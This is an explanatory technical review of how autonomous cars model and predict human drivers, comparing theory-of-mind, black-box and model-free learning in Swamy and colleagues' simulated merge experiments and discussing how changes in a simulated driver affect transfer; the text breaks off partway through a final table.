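# Learned models of human drivers when the driver changes: small and large deviations in simulated driving

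## Background: how a robot car learns about the human beside it

A robot car that shares the road with people has to anticipate what they will do, and one common way to do this is to fit a model to examples of driving. For example, suppose the robot is in the middle lane, coming up behind slow trucks, and the left lane is empty except for a human-driven car a little way back. If the human slows down as the robot moves over, the robot gets in ahead and loses hardly any time, but if the human keeps the same speed, the merge ends in a near miss or a crash. The robot therefore needs to predict how the human will respond to the merge, which may differ from what the human would do if the robot stayed in its lane.

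Engineers traditionally designed robot cars to predict the path of each nearby vehicle as though its driver would not react to the robot, and then to keep clear of that path. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, argued that this leads to defensive driving that other people find hard to interpret. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, gives the extreme cases of cars that never get to merge on a highway or that sit at a four-way stop indefinitely. Sadigh and colleagues proposed that the robot should plan around its own effect on people. In simulation, the resulting car merged in front of a human to make the human slow down, and at an intersection it backed up slightly so that the human would go first. The optimisation produced both moves without anyone programming them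 as signals.

### The vocabulary, with the merge as the example

The *state* is the situation at one instant, here the position, speed and heading of each car. An *action* is what a car does next, which comes down to steering and accelerating or braking. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, a doctoral thesis that sets out the 2016 theory at length, writes the way one state leads to the next as

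$$x^{t+1} = f(x^t, u_R^t, u_H^t)$$

where $x^t$ is the state at step $t$, $u_R^t$ the robot's action and $u_H^t$ the human's. The robot chooses only one of the two actions, so it cannot work out where the cars will end up without some view of the other.

A *reward* is a number that scores a state and the actions taken in it. The merging robot's reward might rise with forward progress and fall steeply when the robot is close to another car or off the edge of the road. The robot tries to maximize its total reward over time, so it may accept a second of hard steering to get a clear lane afterwards.

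A *policy* is a rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does, such as staying in lane when the human's car is two lengths back and closing. A *predictor* is a model that outputs what the human will do next, for example that this human will brake if the robot moves left now. The *planner* is the optimiser that chooses the robot's actions, given a predictor and a reward. In the merge, it compares going in ahead, with the human braking, against letting the human pass and going in behind. Planners of this kind plan only a short way ahead. Sadigh's planner works out a plan for a fixed number of steps, carries out the first step, observes the new state and plans again. Control engineers call this model predictive control. Replanning gives some protection against bad forecasts, because the robot can abandon a merge partway through if the human fails to slow down.

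### Three ways to learn

The later sections compare ways of learning, following two versions of one study. Choudhury, Swamy and colleagues set up this comparison in January 2019 in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human-robot interaction), and Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) redesigned the experiment under the same title. Both versions sort the methods by how much the designer assumes about people.

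With a *model-free policy*, the designer assumes nothing about the human. The robot attempts the merge repeatedly, and a training algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that earned more reward. Both teams used Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard algorithm that alternates between driving with the current policy and making a limited change to it. There is no separate predictor. *Multimodal Probabilistic Model-Based Planning* (2017) explains that such a policy encodes the human's possible actions and their likelihoods only implicitly. The policy learns only what the task requires, but an engineer cannot separate out the human part to inspect it or use it with a different reward.

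A *black-box model* is a predictor, usually a neural network, that its designers fit to behaviour with no assumption about why people act. Swamy and colleagues write theirs as

$$\mathbf{u}_H = g(H_R, H_H, x_R, x_H, \mathbf{u}_R)$$

where bold letters stand for plans, that is, sequences of actions; $H_R$ and $H_H$ are the recent histories of robot and human, and $x_R$ and $x_H$ their present states. The function $g$ was a modest network with three layers of 128 units. A planner then searches for the robot plan that scores best when the human does what $g$ predicts. *Multimodal Probabilistic Model-Based Planning* has a more elaborate example, with a model learned from 1,105 encounters in a driving simulator. In each, two people had to swap lanes before the highway ran out, and at the start it was unclear who would pass whom. With a model like this, a forecast that the human will brake for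 the merging robot rests on recordings in which somebody braked in a similar position.

A *theory-of-mind model* also feeds a planner, but its designers assume that the human is maximising a reward, and training finds only the reward's unknown weights. (Psychologists use "theory of mind" for the assumptions a person makes about how another agent decides.) The model predicts braking because this human would rather lose a little speed than hit another car, and that preference still applies when the two cars are in positions that no recording contains.

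Choudhury and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between bias and variance. A theory of mind is a bias, an assumption built into the model before any data are collected. It keeps the model from overfitting to a few examples. If the assumption is wrong, however, more data will not remove the error, and a black-box model that does not make the assumption should eventually do better.

### The theory-of-mind equations

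The human's reward at one instant is a weighted sum:

$$r_H = \theta^\top \phi(x_H, x_R, u_H, u_R)$$

Here $\phi$ is a list of *features*, quantities that the designer believes drivers care about, and $\theta$ holds the weights, one for each feature. Sadigh's thesis uses five features: distance from the edges of the road, distance from the middle of the lane, speed compared with the limit, heading along the road, and closeness to the other car. Designers write the features by hand and leave them fixed, so only the weights differ from one driver to another.

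Adding up $r_H$ over the planning horizon gives a total, $R_H$, and the model predicts that the human will follow whichever plan makes this total largest, given the robot's plan:

$$\mathbf{u}_H^*(\mathbf{u}_R;\theta) = \arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_H} R_H(x_H, x_R, \mathbf{u}_H, \mathbf{u}_R;\theta)$$

The robot then chooses the plan that makes its own total, $R_R$, largest once the human has responded:

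$$\mathbf{u}_R^* = \arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_R} R_R(x, \mathbf{u}_R, \mathbf{u}_H^*)$$

Here $x$ stands for the states of both cars, and $\mathbf{u}_H^*$ is the human's response from the previous equation. Because this response depends on the robot's plan, the first maximisation is nested inside the second, and the planner must solve the human's problem for every plan it evaluates.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the human makes 3 units of progress by holding speed and 2 by braking. Danger is 1 if the robot merges while the human holds speed, and 0 otherwise. The human weights progress by 1 and danger by −5. If the robot merges, holding speed is worth 3 − 5 = −2 to the human and braking is worth 2, so the human brakes. If the robot waits, holding speed is worth 3 and braking is still worth 2, so the human holds speed. The robot's own reward is 4 for merging ahead of a human who brakes, 2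 for waiting, and −20 for merging into the path of one who holds speed. The robot merges because it predicts that the human will brake, which gives it a reward of 4 rather than the 2 it would get by waiting.

Real plans are continuous, so the planner cannot simply list the options. It improves a plan by small adjustments, and for that it needs the rate at which its total reward changes as the plan changes:

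$$\frac{dR_R}{d\mathbf{u}_R} = \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial \mathbf{u}_H^*}\,\frac{\partial \mathbf{u}_H^*}{\partial \mathbf{u}_R} + \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial \mathbf{u}_R}$$

The second term is the direct effect of the robot's own movement, and the first is its influence through the human. Sadigh obtains the awkward factor, $\partial \mathbf{u}_H^*/\partial \mathbf{u}_R$, from the fact that the slope of $R_H$ is zero at the human's best plan. Differentiating that condition with respect to the robot's plan gives

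$$\frac{\partial \mathbf{u}_H^*}{\partial \mathbf{u}_R} = -\left[\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial \mathbf{u}_H^2}\right]^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial \mathbf{u}_H\,\partial \mathbf{u}_R}$$

If a predictor gives the same forecast whatever the robot does, this factor is zero, so the influence term vanishes and the robot again treats the human as a moving obstacle.

Sadigh and colleagues developed this formulation by simplifying a full two-player game, in which each driver tries to influence the other. Dragan lists three problems with the full game: computing a solution is intractable, there are usually many equilibria with no way to tell which one the human has in mind, and people do not make everyday decisions that way. In the simplified version, the human takes the robot's plan as fixed and chooses the best response to it. Economists call this a leader-follower or Stackelberg game. The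 approach is still in use. *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, includes a controller in which the leading car picks its action by anticipating the follower's best response.

This simplification makes the strong assumption that the human knows the robot's plan. Swamy and colleagues say this amounts to reading the robot's mind. Sadigh argues that the horizon is short enough for a person to extrapolate from what the robot has just been doing. That seems reasonable for a gradual merge but much less plausible for a sudden swerve, and Sadigh concedes that the model would work badly in adversarial situations. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (2025) loosens the assumption about roles, so that either driver may lead or follow and both may try to lead at once. More fundamentally, the assumption that drivers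 are rational may leave out distraction, confusion and rule-breaking, as the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) points out.

Sadigh tested the planner with ten licensed drivers in a simple two-dimensional driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In one scenario, the robot's reward included a penalty on the human's speed, which led the robot to merge in front of the human. The drivers went significantly slower than they did beside a robot without the penalty, as the model predicted, but the model got the size of the slowdown only roughly right. The evidence is limited because there were only ten drivers and they faced no physical danger.

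### Where the weights and the data come from

Nobody can read $\theta$ off a driver. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the reward weights that best explain observed behaviour. Sadigh's version supposes that people are noisily rational, so that a plan becomes exponentially more probable as its total reward rises:

$$P(\mathbf{u}_H \mid x, \mathbf{u}_R, \theta) = \frac{\exp R_H(x, \mathbf{u}_R, \mathbf{u}_H;\theta)}{\int \exp R_H(x, \mathbf{u}_R, \tilde{\mathbf{u}}_H;\theta)\, d\tilde{\mathbf{u}}_H}$$

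The integral runs over all the plans the human might have followed. The algorithm then looks for the weights that make the recorded driving most probable. If a driver gives up speed by braking early for merging cars, the algorithm estimates a higher weight for keeping clear of other cars. The demonstrations for Sadigh's model came from one person driving in a simulator among robot cars that followed precomputed routes.

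Training data for any predictor are either off-policy or on-policy. Engineers collect *off-policy data* while the robot drives differently than it would with its current model. They can also use recordings of people reacting to other people, which makes off-policy data cheap and safe to collect. However, these data suffer from covariate shift, a difference between the inputs in the training data and the inputs the model receives in use. Engineers collect *on-policy data* while the robot drives with its current model. They fit a model, let the robot drive with it, add the new encounters to the data and fit again. This keeps the data relevant to what the robot does, but people have to share the road with it while its model is still poor.

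Researchers use *simulated humans*, programs that drive the other car, in large part because testing robots around real people is risky and expensive. Swamy and colleagues note that a fair comparison in the real world would involve robots failing around real people, at immense expense. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, add that a prototype might be unsafe on the road even under highly controlled conditions. They also note that realistic driving simulators are slow and costly to use and still do not guarantee realistic behaviour.

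Simulated humans have a scientific advantage too. The researcher wrote the program, and so knows the driver's features and weights and how many steps ahead the driver plans. The researcher can change one of these, hold everything else fixed and measure the effect on the robot, which no experiment on real drivers allows. But a simulated human is only a hypothesis about people. Siebinga and colleagues observe that many of the driver models used in such simulations have never been checked against natural driving. The results are best read as showing how a method behaves if real people drive like the simulated ones.

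### One driver in training, another on the road

Suppose the made-up merge has a new human who differs from the old one only in putting a weight of −0.5 on danger instead of −5. When the robot merges, holding speed is now worth 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 to the human and braking is still worth 2, so the human does not brake. A robot whose predictor still uses the old weight will merge anyway and get −20, when it would have got 2 by waiting.

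Sadigh remarks that some real drivers will never brake to let another car in, while others gladly make room. The *original driver* is the simulated human that a model or policy was trained against, and a *changed driver* is a simulated human whose planning, preferences or reactions differ from the original driver's. *Retraining* means fitting the model again on data from the changed driver, and *transfer* means using a trained model or policy with a changed driver without retraining.

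An option between these two is to adjust the weights during the drive. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (2018) does this with a robot that edges forward at an intersection partly to find out what sort of driver it is dealing with. The robot keeps a probability for each candidate set of weights and raises it when the human acts as those weights would predict. This can help when a driver cares less about danger, but it helps less when the driver plans fewer steps ahead or cannot see the robot, because there may be no set of weights that describes such a driver well.

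A changed driver can differ from the original in any of these respects, by a little or a lot. The question is how a model or policy learned with one driver performs with another, and whether its performance depends more on the size of the change, the kind of change, or which of the three ways of learning produced the robot's behaviour.

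## The driving experiment and its results with the original driver

Swamy and colleagues ran their driving experiment in two versions, each with a different task for the robot. They posted the first version as a preprint on 4 January 2019, with Choudhury and Swamy as equal first authors, and the redesigned version on 22 May 2020. The redesigned version kept the same title and preprint number, so a citation may give its year as 2019. Their March 2019 conference paper has the same abstract as the January preprint, so citations of it almost certainly refer to results from the first task.

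### The simulated driver

Both versions use the same original driver. Its state is $(x, y, v, \alpha)$, where $x$ is the car's position across the road, $y$ its position along the road, $v$ its speed and $\alpha$ its heading. Its action is $u = (a, \omega)$, where $a$ is acceleration and $\omega$ is angular velocity, the rate at which the car turns. At each step the driver looks five steps ahead, finds the plan with the lowest total cost, carries out the first action and plans again. A cost is a reward with the sign reversed, and the driver's cost at any instant is a weighted sum of five features:

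| Feature | Cost | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Car proximity | $\mathcal{N}\big((x_R, y_R) \mid (x_H, y_H), \sigma_{car}^2\big)$ | Not wanting to hit the robot |
| Lane edge | $\mathcal{N}(L_l \mid x_t, \sigma_{lane}^2) + \mathcal{N}(L_r \mid x_t, \sigma_{lane}^2)$ | Preferring the middle of the lane |
| Forward progress | $-(y_{t+1} - y_t)$ | Wanting to get ahead |
| Bounded control | $e^{a - a_{max}} + e^{\omega - \omega_{max}}$ | Preferring a smooth ride, within what the car can do |
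| Off-road | $e^{x_t - R_l} + e^{R_r - x_t}$ | Wanting to stay on the road |

Here $\mathcal{N}(\cdot \mid m, \sigma^2)$ is a bell curve centred at $m$ with width $\sigma$. $L_l$ and $L_r$ are the left and right edges of the lane, and $R_l$ and $R_r$ those of the road. The off-road cost is lowest in the middle of the road and grows exponentially towards either side. As printed, the bounded-control formula penalises hard acceleration but not hard braking, and it penalises turning in only one direction. The program presumably also limited braking and turning in the other direction.

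The car-proximity cost depends only on the distance between the centres of the two cars, so a car alongside adds the same cost as a car the same distance ahead. Siebinga and colleagues' own driver model, which uses a similar bell curve, gives a sense of scale. At its narrowest sideways width, 1.4 metres, about 95% of the sideways influence lies within 2.8 metres. With lanes 4 metres wide and cars 2 metres wide, the other car has to cross the lane marking before this driver begins to react to it. Recordings of a robot that stays in its own lane would therefore contain little evidence of how such a driver responds to a merge.

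Swamy and colleagues tuned the weights until the driving looked plausible in a series of scenarios. Following Sadigh and colleagues, they also assumed that the driver knows the robot's plan. This driver matches the theory-of-mind model exactly, with the same features and the same way of planning, so we would expect the model to do well. The size of its advantage and the ways the other methods failed are more informative.

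### The two tasks

In the first version, the robot starts behind the human in the same lane. Its reward is much like the human's, except that forward progress counts ten times as much, which makes the robot aggressive. It loses progress if it brakes to stay behind, and it is penalized for crossing lane edges if it swings out to overtake. It does best by pressing forward so that the human moves aside, while staying in the middle of the lane as much as possible. Swamy and colleagues chose this task because the robot can only do well if it accounts for its influence on the human. They were not recommending this behavior for real roads.

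The redesigned version has three lanes. The robot starts in the middle lane, ahead of the human, who starts in either the middle or the left lane. Two trucks farther ahead occupy the middle and right lanes, and the robot's reward now includes a penalty for hitting them. The robot gets the most reward by merging into the left lane in front of the human, who slows down to make room. Waiting for the human to pass and then merging behind is safe, but the robot makes much less progress.

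Swamy and colleagues replaced the first task because they realised that "most wrong predictions would lead to the correct plan". For example, the predictor might forecast that the human will move right when the robot comes up from behind, but the human would actually move left. The lane ahead will be clear either way, so the robot's best plan is to drive straight on. A score in this task is therefore weak evidence of how good the predictions are. In the merge, the robot should go ahead if the human will brake and wait if the human will hold speed, so a wrong forecast usually produces the wrong plan.

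This explanation does not fit all of the first version's results. If the robot can pass the human with nearly any prediction, even a badly trained black-box model should succeed. Swamy and colleagues write in the redesigned version that a black-box approach would perform very well from the start in a task like the first. Yet one of the two black-box models in the first version never learned to pass, and they don't explain the discrepancy in either version. Their argument for the redesign is sound as a point about the task, but it may overstate how easy the first task was in practice.

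### How each method trained

The theory-of-mind model and the off-policy black-box model learned from the same kind of recordings. The team placed the simulated human near another vehicle, which followed trajectories fixed in advance, and recorded how the human responded. In the redesigned version, this vehicle was a robot driving at constant velocity. The team then used inverse reinforcement learning to find the weights for the theory-of-mind model, and trained the black-box model's neural network to reproduce the human's recorded actions. The recordings contained only the two cars' actions, not their plans, because an observer on a real road could not see the plans.

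A network trained in this way can be accurate on test data and still forecast poorly when the robot uses it. If its test error rate is $\varepsilon$, its errors over a forecast of $T$ steps can grow in proportion to $\varepsilon T^2$, so doubling the length of the forecast may quadruple the error. The errors compound because an early mistake carries the forecast into situations that the training data do not cover, where further mistakes are more likely. The robot's own planning adds to this covariate shift, so Swamy and colleagues trained a second black-box model on-policy.

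The redesigned version adds a third training regime, which the team called idealised. On-policy data cover whatever the robot happens to do, which may never include the best thing it could do. Swamy and colleagues therefore worked out how the robot would drive if it knew the human's true behaviour, had it drive that way from various starting positions, and mixed the resulting data with on-policy data. The ideal data alone gave worse results. The team admitted that this method in a sense cheats, since a robot that already knew the human's true behaviour would not need a predictor. But they argued that recordings of people driving among other people might supply similar data in situations where the best thing for a robot to do is what a person would do.

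In the redesigned version, Swamy and colleagues also began by training both kinds of predictor on data from the human driving alone, so that the predictors started with the basics, such as staying in lane and speeding up to the speed limit. These data included nothing about how the human responds to another car.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the model-free method, was hard to fit into the experiment because the original driver responds to the robot's plan, and a model-free policy does not make one. In the first version, the simulated human used the policy to predict what the robot would do next. In the redesigned version, the human received a substitute plan, computed as though the human would continue at constant velocity. PPO therefore trained with a slightly different simulated human from the one used with the other methods. The team also limited the largest penalties and ended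 an episode early after a crash or a drive off the road, so that a few very bad scores would not dominate the training.

The two versions differ in how much testing lies behind each result:

| | First version (January 2019) | Redesigned version (May 2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's starting position | Behind the human | Ahead of the human, with trucks blocking two of three lanes |
| Best manoeuvre | Make the human move over | Merge in front of the human |
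| Black-box training regimes | Off-policy, on-policy | Off-policy, on-policy, idealised |
| Test situations | 25, drawn in the same way as the training situations | Drawn from a harder subset of the training situations |
| Training runs at each data size, theory-of-mind and black-box | 30 | 5 |
| Training runs, PPO | 1 | 4 |

Swamy and colleagues trained PPO so few times because each run needed far more data. Five runs at each data size should be enough to show whether a robot learns to merge at all, but they are weak evidence for which of two methods with similar scores is better.

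### Results when the robot starts behind the human

In the first version, the theory-of-mind model earned the highest reward and needed the least data. It had settled by about 250 samples with most of the simulated drivers. The robot drove almost straight ahead and forced the human out of the centre lane.

The off-policy black-box model was trained on the same recordings, but the robot never passed when using it. Swamy and colleagues suggest that the robot failed because the planner put it in encounters unlike the recorded ones, and the human responded differently in them. The theory-of-mind model also had to predict the human's responses in these unfamiliar encounters, but it could compute them from its learned weights.

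With on-policy training, the black-box model eventually came close to the theory-of-mind model, but Swamy and colleagues report that it needed about a hundred times as much data. The robot did get past the human, though less smoothly, because it changed lanes itself and the human moved aside less. The robot's reward gave no credit for courtesy, so this counted as a shortfall, even though a bystander might prefer it. The researchers think the iterative training had settled on a model that was accurate for the encounters the robot kept producing but not for the better ones it never tried.

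PPO needed several orders of magnitude more data again and still got less reward. Much of this gap probably arose because PPO had to learn how a car moves by trial and error, while the other methods were given the equations, rather than from any difference in predicting people. Swamy and colleagues tried to compensate by first training the policy on an empty road, without counting those samples, but once they added the human, the policy did no better than an untrained one. Gradually phasing out the empty-road episodes did not help much, and neither did using a simpler human who no longer needed to know the robot's future plan.

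### Results when the robot starts ahead of the human

The redesigned task produced a clearer difference between the methods, even before either predictor was trained on interaction data. After training on the human driving alone, the theory-of-mind model and the black-box model made very similar predictions. However, the robot merged in front of the human when it used the theory-of-mind model and waited for the human to pass when it used the black-box model.

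Swamy and colleagues attribute this to how each model's prediction changes with the robot's plan. The black-box model had learned from a human who had nobody to react to, so its forecast hardly depended on what the robot did, and the influence factor $\partial \mathbf{u}_H^*/\partial \mathbf{u}_R$ was close to zero. The planner therefore predicted that moving left would not make the human slow down, so the robot treated the human as a moving obstacle and merged behind. Sadigh and colleagues illustrated the same contrast in 2016.

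For the theory-of-mind model, the factor follows from the driver's features. It is proportional to the mixed derivative of the human's total reward $R_H$ with respect to the two plans. Only one of the five features, car proximity, contains the robot's position, and the other four drop out when we differentiate with respect to the robot's plan. That leaves

$$\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial \mathbf{u}_H\,\partial \mathbf{u}_R} = -\theta_{car}\,\frac{\partial^2 C_{car}}{\partial \mathbf{u}_H\,\partial \mathbf{u}_R}$$

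where $C_{car}$ is the car-proximity cost added up over the five steps and $\theta_{car}$ is its weight. As long as this weight is not zero and the cars are near enough for the bell curve not to be flat, the model predicts that the human will respond to the robot. Nobody has to show it an example of a human doing so.

The weight is a weak point in this result. Data from a person driving alone can't show how much that person minds being close to another car, so the nonzero weight after the first stage of training must come largely from its initial value. Swamy and colleagues concede that with a different initial weight, and with data in which the cars did not influence each other, the theory-of-mind model would have done no better than the off-policy and on-policy black-box models. Its early success therefore depended on a lucky choice of initial weight as well as the model's structure.

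Adding off-policy data raised the robot's reward further with the theory-of-mind model but did not help the black-box model. A robot cruising at constant velocity affects the human only mildly, while a merge requires the robot to predict a strong effect. The theory-of-mind model can generalize from one to the other because the same cost function governs both. The black-box model would have had to extrapolate, and apparently could not.

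On-policy training had nearly closed the gap in the first task, but in the merge it did not improve the robot's reward at all. In the made-up merge, suppose the network predicts that the human will hold speed whatever the robot does. Merging then appears to be worth −20 and waiting 2, so the robot waits. The human drives past at a steady speed, as predicted, and this encounter goes into the data for the next round of training. Because the prediction was correct on these data, the next round doesn't change it. The robot would have to attempt a merge to find out that the human brakes, but it won't attempt one while waiting appears to be worth more.

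The two tasks probably gave opposite results for on-policy training because an untrained robot makes different mistakes in each. In the first task, it drove forward without knowing how to avoid the human, which brought the two cars close together and produced plenty of data about how the human reacts. In the second, it held back, so the human had nothing to react to in the data it collected. If this is right, on-policy data correct a model much more readily when its errors make the robot reckless than when they make it cautious. This is a problem for training robots around real people, because one would want those robots to start out cautious.

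The idealised data ended the deadlock because they included the human's response to well-executed merges. Trained on them, the black-box model eventually matched the theory-of-mind model's reward, but it needed roughly ten times as much data. In Swamy and colleagues' illustration at 2,000 samples, the robot with the black-box model still waited for the human to pass, while the robot with the theory-of-mind model went in front. The comparison had the same outcome when the team removed the limits on how hard the cars could accelerate and turn.

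A robot can also fail to merge because of its planner. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) compared a short-horizon planner with planners that add a longer-range layer, in similar simulated tasks. In an easy merge, the short-horizon car got in front of the human, but slowly. In a harder one, where it started further back, it overtook the human but never changed lanes, while the cars with the longer-range layer completed the manoeuvre. When it started directly behind the human, it accelerated and then braked to stay there. Swamy and colleagues also used a short horizon, and they warn that it affected their results. But the short horizon cannot fully explain why the black-box robot waited, because the robot with the theory-of-mind model used the same kind of planner and merged.

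Swamy and colleagues expect that, without idealised data, a robot could collect the missing data itself by deliberately exploring, sometimes trying a merge that its model rated poorly. This would require more data and lead to more bad encounters. Recordings of people merging in front of one another might also work, if they are similar enough to the robot's task. The team tested neither idea, so the experiment does not show how much of the black-box model's disadvantage would remain after realistic training.

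PPO also did badly in the merge, where it again used several orders of magnitude more data than the other methods without matching their rewards. The task required precise steering, and PPO explores by adding random noise to its actions, which makes a clean merge hard to find by chance. The gap was so wide that Swamy and colleagues left PPO out of their later comparison of the two kinds of predictor with changed drivers.

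## What makes a change in a driver small or large

In both versions of their study, Swamy and colleagues report that trained models transfer better when the changes in the driver are small. They built seven changed drivers for the first version and added an eighth for the redesigned version. The changes represent mistakes that a robot's designers might make about people.

### Drivers who plan differently

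The *obstructed-view* driver sees another car only inside a double cone with a vertex angle of 45°, presumably with one half pointing forwards and the other backwards, whereas the original driver sees all the way round. If 45° is the full width of each half, the driver sees only a quarter of its surroundings. With lanes 4 metres wide, a car in the middle of the next lane then stays out of sight until it is nearly 10 metres ahead or behind. A robot will take more risks than its planner predicts if it assumes this driver can see it.

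The *lane-prediction* driver is overcautious. If the robot turns even slightly towards this driver's lane, the driver swerves out of the lane. Because the driver responds to the robot's heading rather than its plan, it may react to a manoeuvre that the robot was not going to complete.

The *myopic* driver plans one step ahead instead of five. It has the same features and weights as the original, but a collision three steps away has no effect on what it does now.

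### Drivers with different preferences

The lines of equal cost around a nearby car are circles for the original driver but longer than they are wide for the *nonisotropic-distance* driver. The two versions of the study give opposite reasons for the change. Swamy and colleagues first say that people are more comfortable with cars behind them than beside them, but in the redesigned version they say that some people are more comfortable with cars beside them than in their own lane. If the long axis lies along the road, only the later reason fits, because a car directly ahead or behind then adds more cost than a car at the same distance to the side. Neither version gives the proportions in numbers.

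The *bounded-controls* driver has half the original's limits on acceleration and turning. In the acceleration term of the driver's cost, halving the limit gives

$$e^{a - a_{max}/2} = e^{a_{max}/2}\, e^{a - a_{max}}$$

As printed, the change only multiplies the cost of accelerating by a constant. A theory-of-mind model could represent it by putting more weight on the bounded-control feature. The fit would usually be imperfect, because the same weight applies to the turning term, which has a different multiplier, $e^{\omega_{max}/2}$. Swamy and colleagues class this as a change in preferences, but they also describe it as a reduced ability to react, and that description could equally fit a driver with a worse car.

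The *blindspot-protective* driver dislikes having another car in its blind spots. The team added bell-shaped penalties there, so the driver may speed up or slow down to keep them clear. This driver can see a car there, unlike the obstructed-view driver. The theory-of-mind model has no feature for blind spots, so no choice of weights can reproduce this preference exactly.

### The panicking and aggressive drivers

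The *panicking* driver has the slower speed of the bounded-controls driver and stops immediately if another car is less than two car-lengths behind. Swamy and colleagues intended it to resemble an inexperienced driver. In the first version, they put panicking in its own group, for drivers who follow a simple heuristic, and called it the change furthest from the theory-of-mind assumptions. In the redesigned version, they list it among the changed preferences, although their illustration's caption still calls it a heuristic. The earlier grouping seems better, because this driver does not weigh the benefit of stopping against anything else.

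The *aggressive* driver appears only in the redesigned version. Swamy and colleagues designed it to create dangerous situations for a robot that relies on the theory-of-mind assumptions. It tries to stay in front of the robot, as a person might if they worried that a self-driving car ahead of them would brake for no reason. The team flipped the sign of the car-avoidance feature, which turns a penalty into a reward, and moved the centre of the bell curve to a spot in front of the robot. If they had only flipped the sign, the reward would have been highest at the robot's own position, and the driver would have tried to hit it.

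Other researchers use "aggressive" for a much milder change. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of simulated drivers for testing driving policies. The aggressive driver has a speed limit of 45 metres per second, compared with 20 for the normal driver, and a tenth of the normal penalty for collisions. It still tries to avoid other cars, but less strongly.

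### Three meanings of size

Swamy and colleagues don't define a numerical measure of how far each changed driver is from the original. "Small" could refer to the change in the driver's parameters, in the driver's actions in the situations that arise, or in the robot's best response.

Parameters are the easiest of these to read off, but they have no common unit. The myopic driver loses four of its five planning steps, the obstructed-view driver loses perhaps three quarters of its view, and the bounded-controls driver loses half of its limits. These fractions do not rank the drivers by size of change. *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Pu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes five kinds of difference between agents: what they observe, how the world affects them, how they affect the world, their objectives, and how they choose actions from their observations. In this scheme,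 the obstructed-view driver differs in observation, the blindspot-protective driver in objective, and the panicking driver in its rule for choosing actions. Hu and colleagues compute a separate distance for each kind of difference before attempting an overall one.

Even within a single program, a large change to a parameter may have little effect. Distelzweig and colleagues trained a network to drive under many different reward weights, given to it as inputs, and then changed one setting at a time. They tested it in 1,000 busy scenes taken from recorded traffic, with the other cars controlled by a standard car-following formula. Reducing the weight on lane alignment about fiftyfold made almost no difference to how well the car stayed aligned with its lane, apparently because other parts of the reward already kept it there. A tenfold cut in the collision penalty raised the at-fault collision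 rate only from 3.7% to 4.9%. Halving the speed limit, by contrast, cut the average speed from 8.95 to 6.72 metres per second and raised the number of uncomfortable manoeuvres from 0.62 to 4.83 per episode.

Measuring the change in actions avoids the problem of units, but the measured size then depends on the task. A blind spot has no effect if the robot never enters it. Swamy and colleagues note that in the first task, where the robot comes up from behind, it is almost never in the human's blind spot, and that lane prediction has no effect because both cars start in the same lane. In the redesigned task, the robot cuts across from the next lane, and a driver with an obstructed view may well fail to see it.

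The panicking driver shows the same dependence more clearly. In the first task, the robot triggers the emergency stop as soon as it gets close, and then has a stationary car in front of it. In the redesigned task, a robot that merges ahead of the human may never trigger the stop, in which case the human is in effect a bounded-controls driver. This is consistent with Swamy and colleagues' description of the redesigned task, which groups panicking with the myopic and bounded-controls changes as ones that make the human slower. A robot that waits and merges behind the human could still trigger the stop. The size of the change therefore depends on how the robot drives as well as on the road layout.

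A driver can also act differently without the robot needing to change its own behavior. Rahman, Fosong and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity*, call such differences superficial. In their example, a learner earns a reward by reaching the same landmark as its teammate. The learner should go to landmark A however different the routes its teammates take there, but it needs a new response when a teammate heads for landmark B.

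The lane-prediction driver may differ superficially from the original in the redesigned task. As defined, it should swerve out of the left lane when the robot turns towards it, whereas the original driver would brake. Either reaction can leave room for the robot, so merging may still be the robot's best move. Swamy and colleagues say that this driver and the blindspot-protective one "behave similarly enough" to the original. For the lane-prediction driver, the similarity may lie more in the robot's best response than in the driver's own behavior.

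### A worked example

Suppose a driver yields to a merging robot when $4w$ exceeds 2, where $w$ is the driver's weight on avoiding other cars, 4 is the amount of danger that yielding avoids, and 2 is the progress lost by yielding. The original driver has $w = 0.52$, so $4w = 2.08$ and the driver yields. Lowering $w$ by 0.04, to 0.48, gives $4w = 1.92$, so the driver holds speed. Raising $w$ by 1.48, to 2.0, is a change 37 times as large, but it gives $4w = 8$, so the driver still yields.

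In the made-up merge, the robot's reward is 4 for merging ahead of a driver who yields, 2 for waiting, and −20 for merging into the path of a driver who doesn't yield. With these rewards, the robot should merge ahead of the drivers with weights of 0.52 and 2.0 and wait for the driver with a weight of 0.48. The driver's actions and the robot's best response change together in this case, and the size of the parameter change predicts neither well.

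The jump occurs because the driver always chooses the better option. Xu (2025) proves more generally, in *The Policy Cliff*, that small changes in the reward cause only small changes in optimal behaviour as long as every situation has a single best action. Where two actions tie, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can switch the behaviour from one to the other. Xu's main subject is language models, but the theorems cover a wide class of decision problems. Physical limits can create thresholds too. In an example from *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024), slightly speeding up a treadmill doesn't change the best policy for an agent much faster than the treadmill, but it can for one that is barely faster. Similarly, halving a driver's limits might matter only in encounters where the driver could barely make room before.

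Xu also proves that the jump disappears when the agent's choices are suitably noisy. Suppose the driver is noisily rational, as Sadigh's version of inverse reinforcement learning assumes. The probability of yielding is then

$$P(\text{yield}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(4w-2)}}$$

and the robot should merge only if this probability exceeds about 92%, given the same rewards.

| Weight $w$ | Driver who always takes the better option | Robot's best response | Noisy driver's chance of yielding | Robot's best response |
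|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 (original) | Yields | Merge | 52% | Wait |
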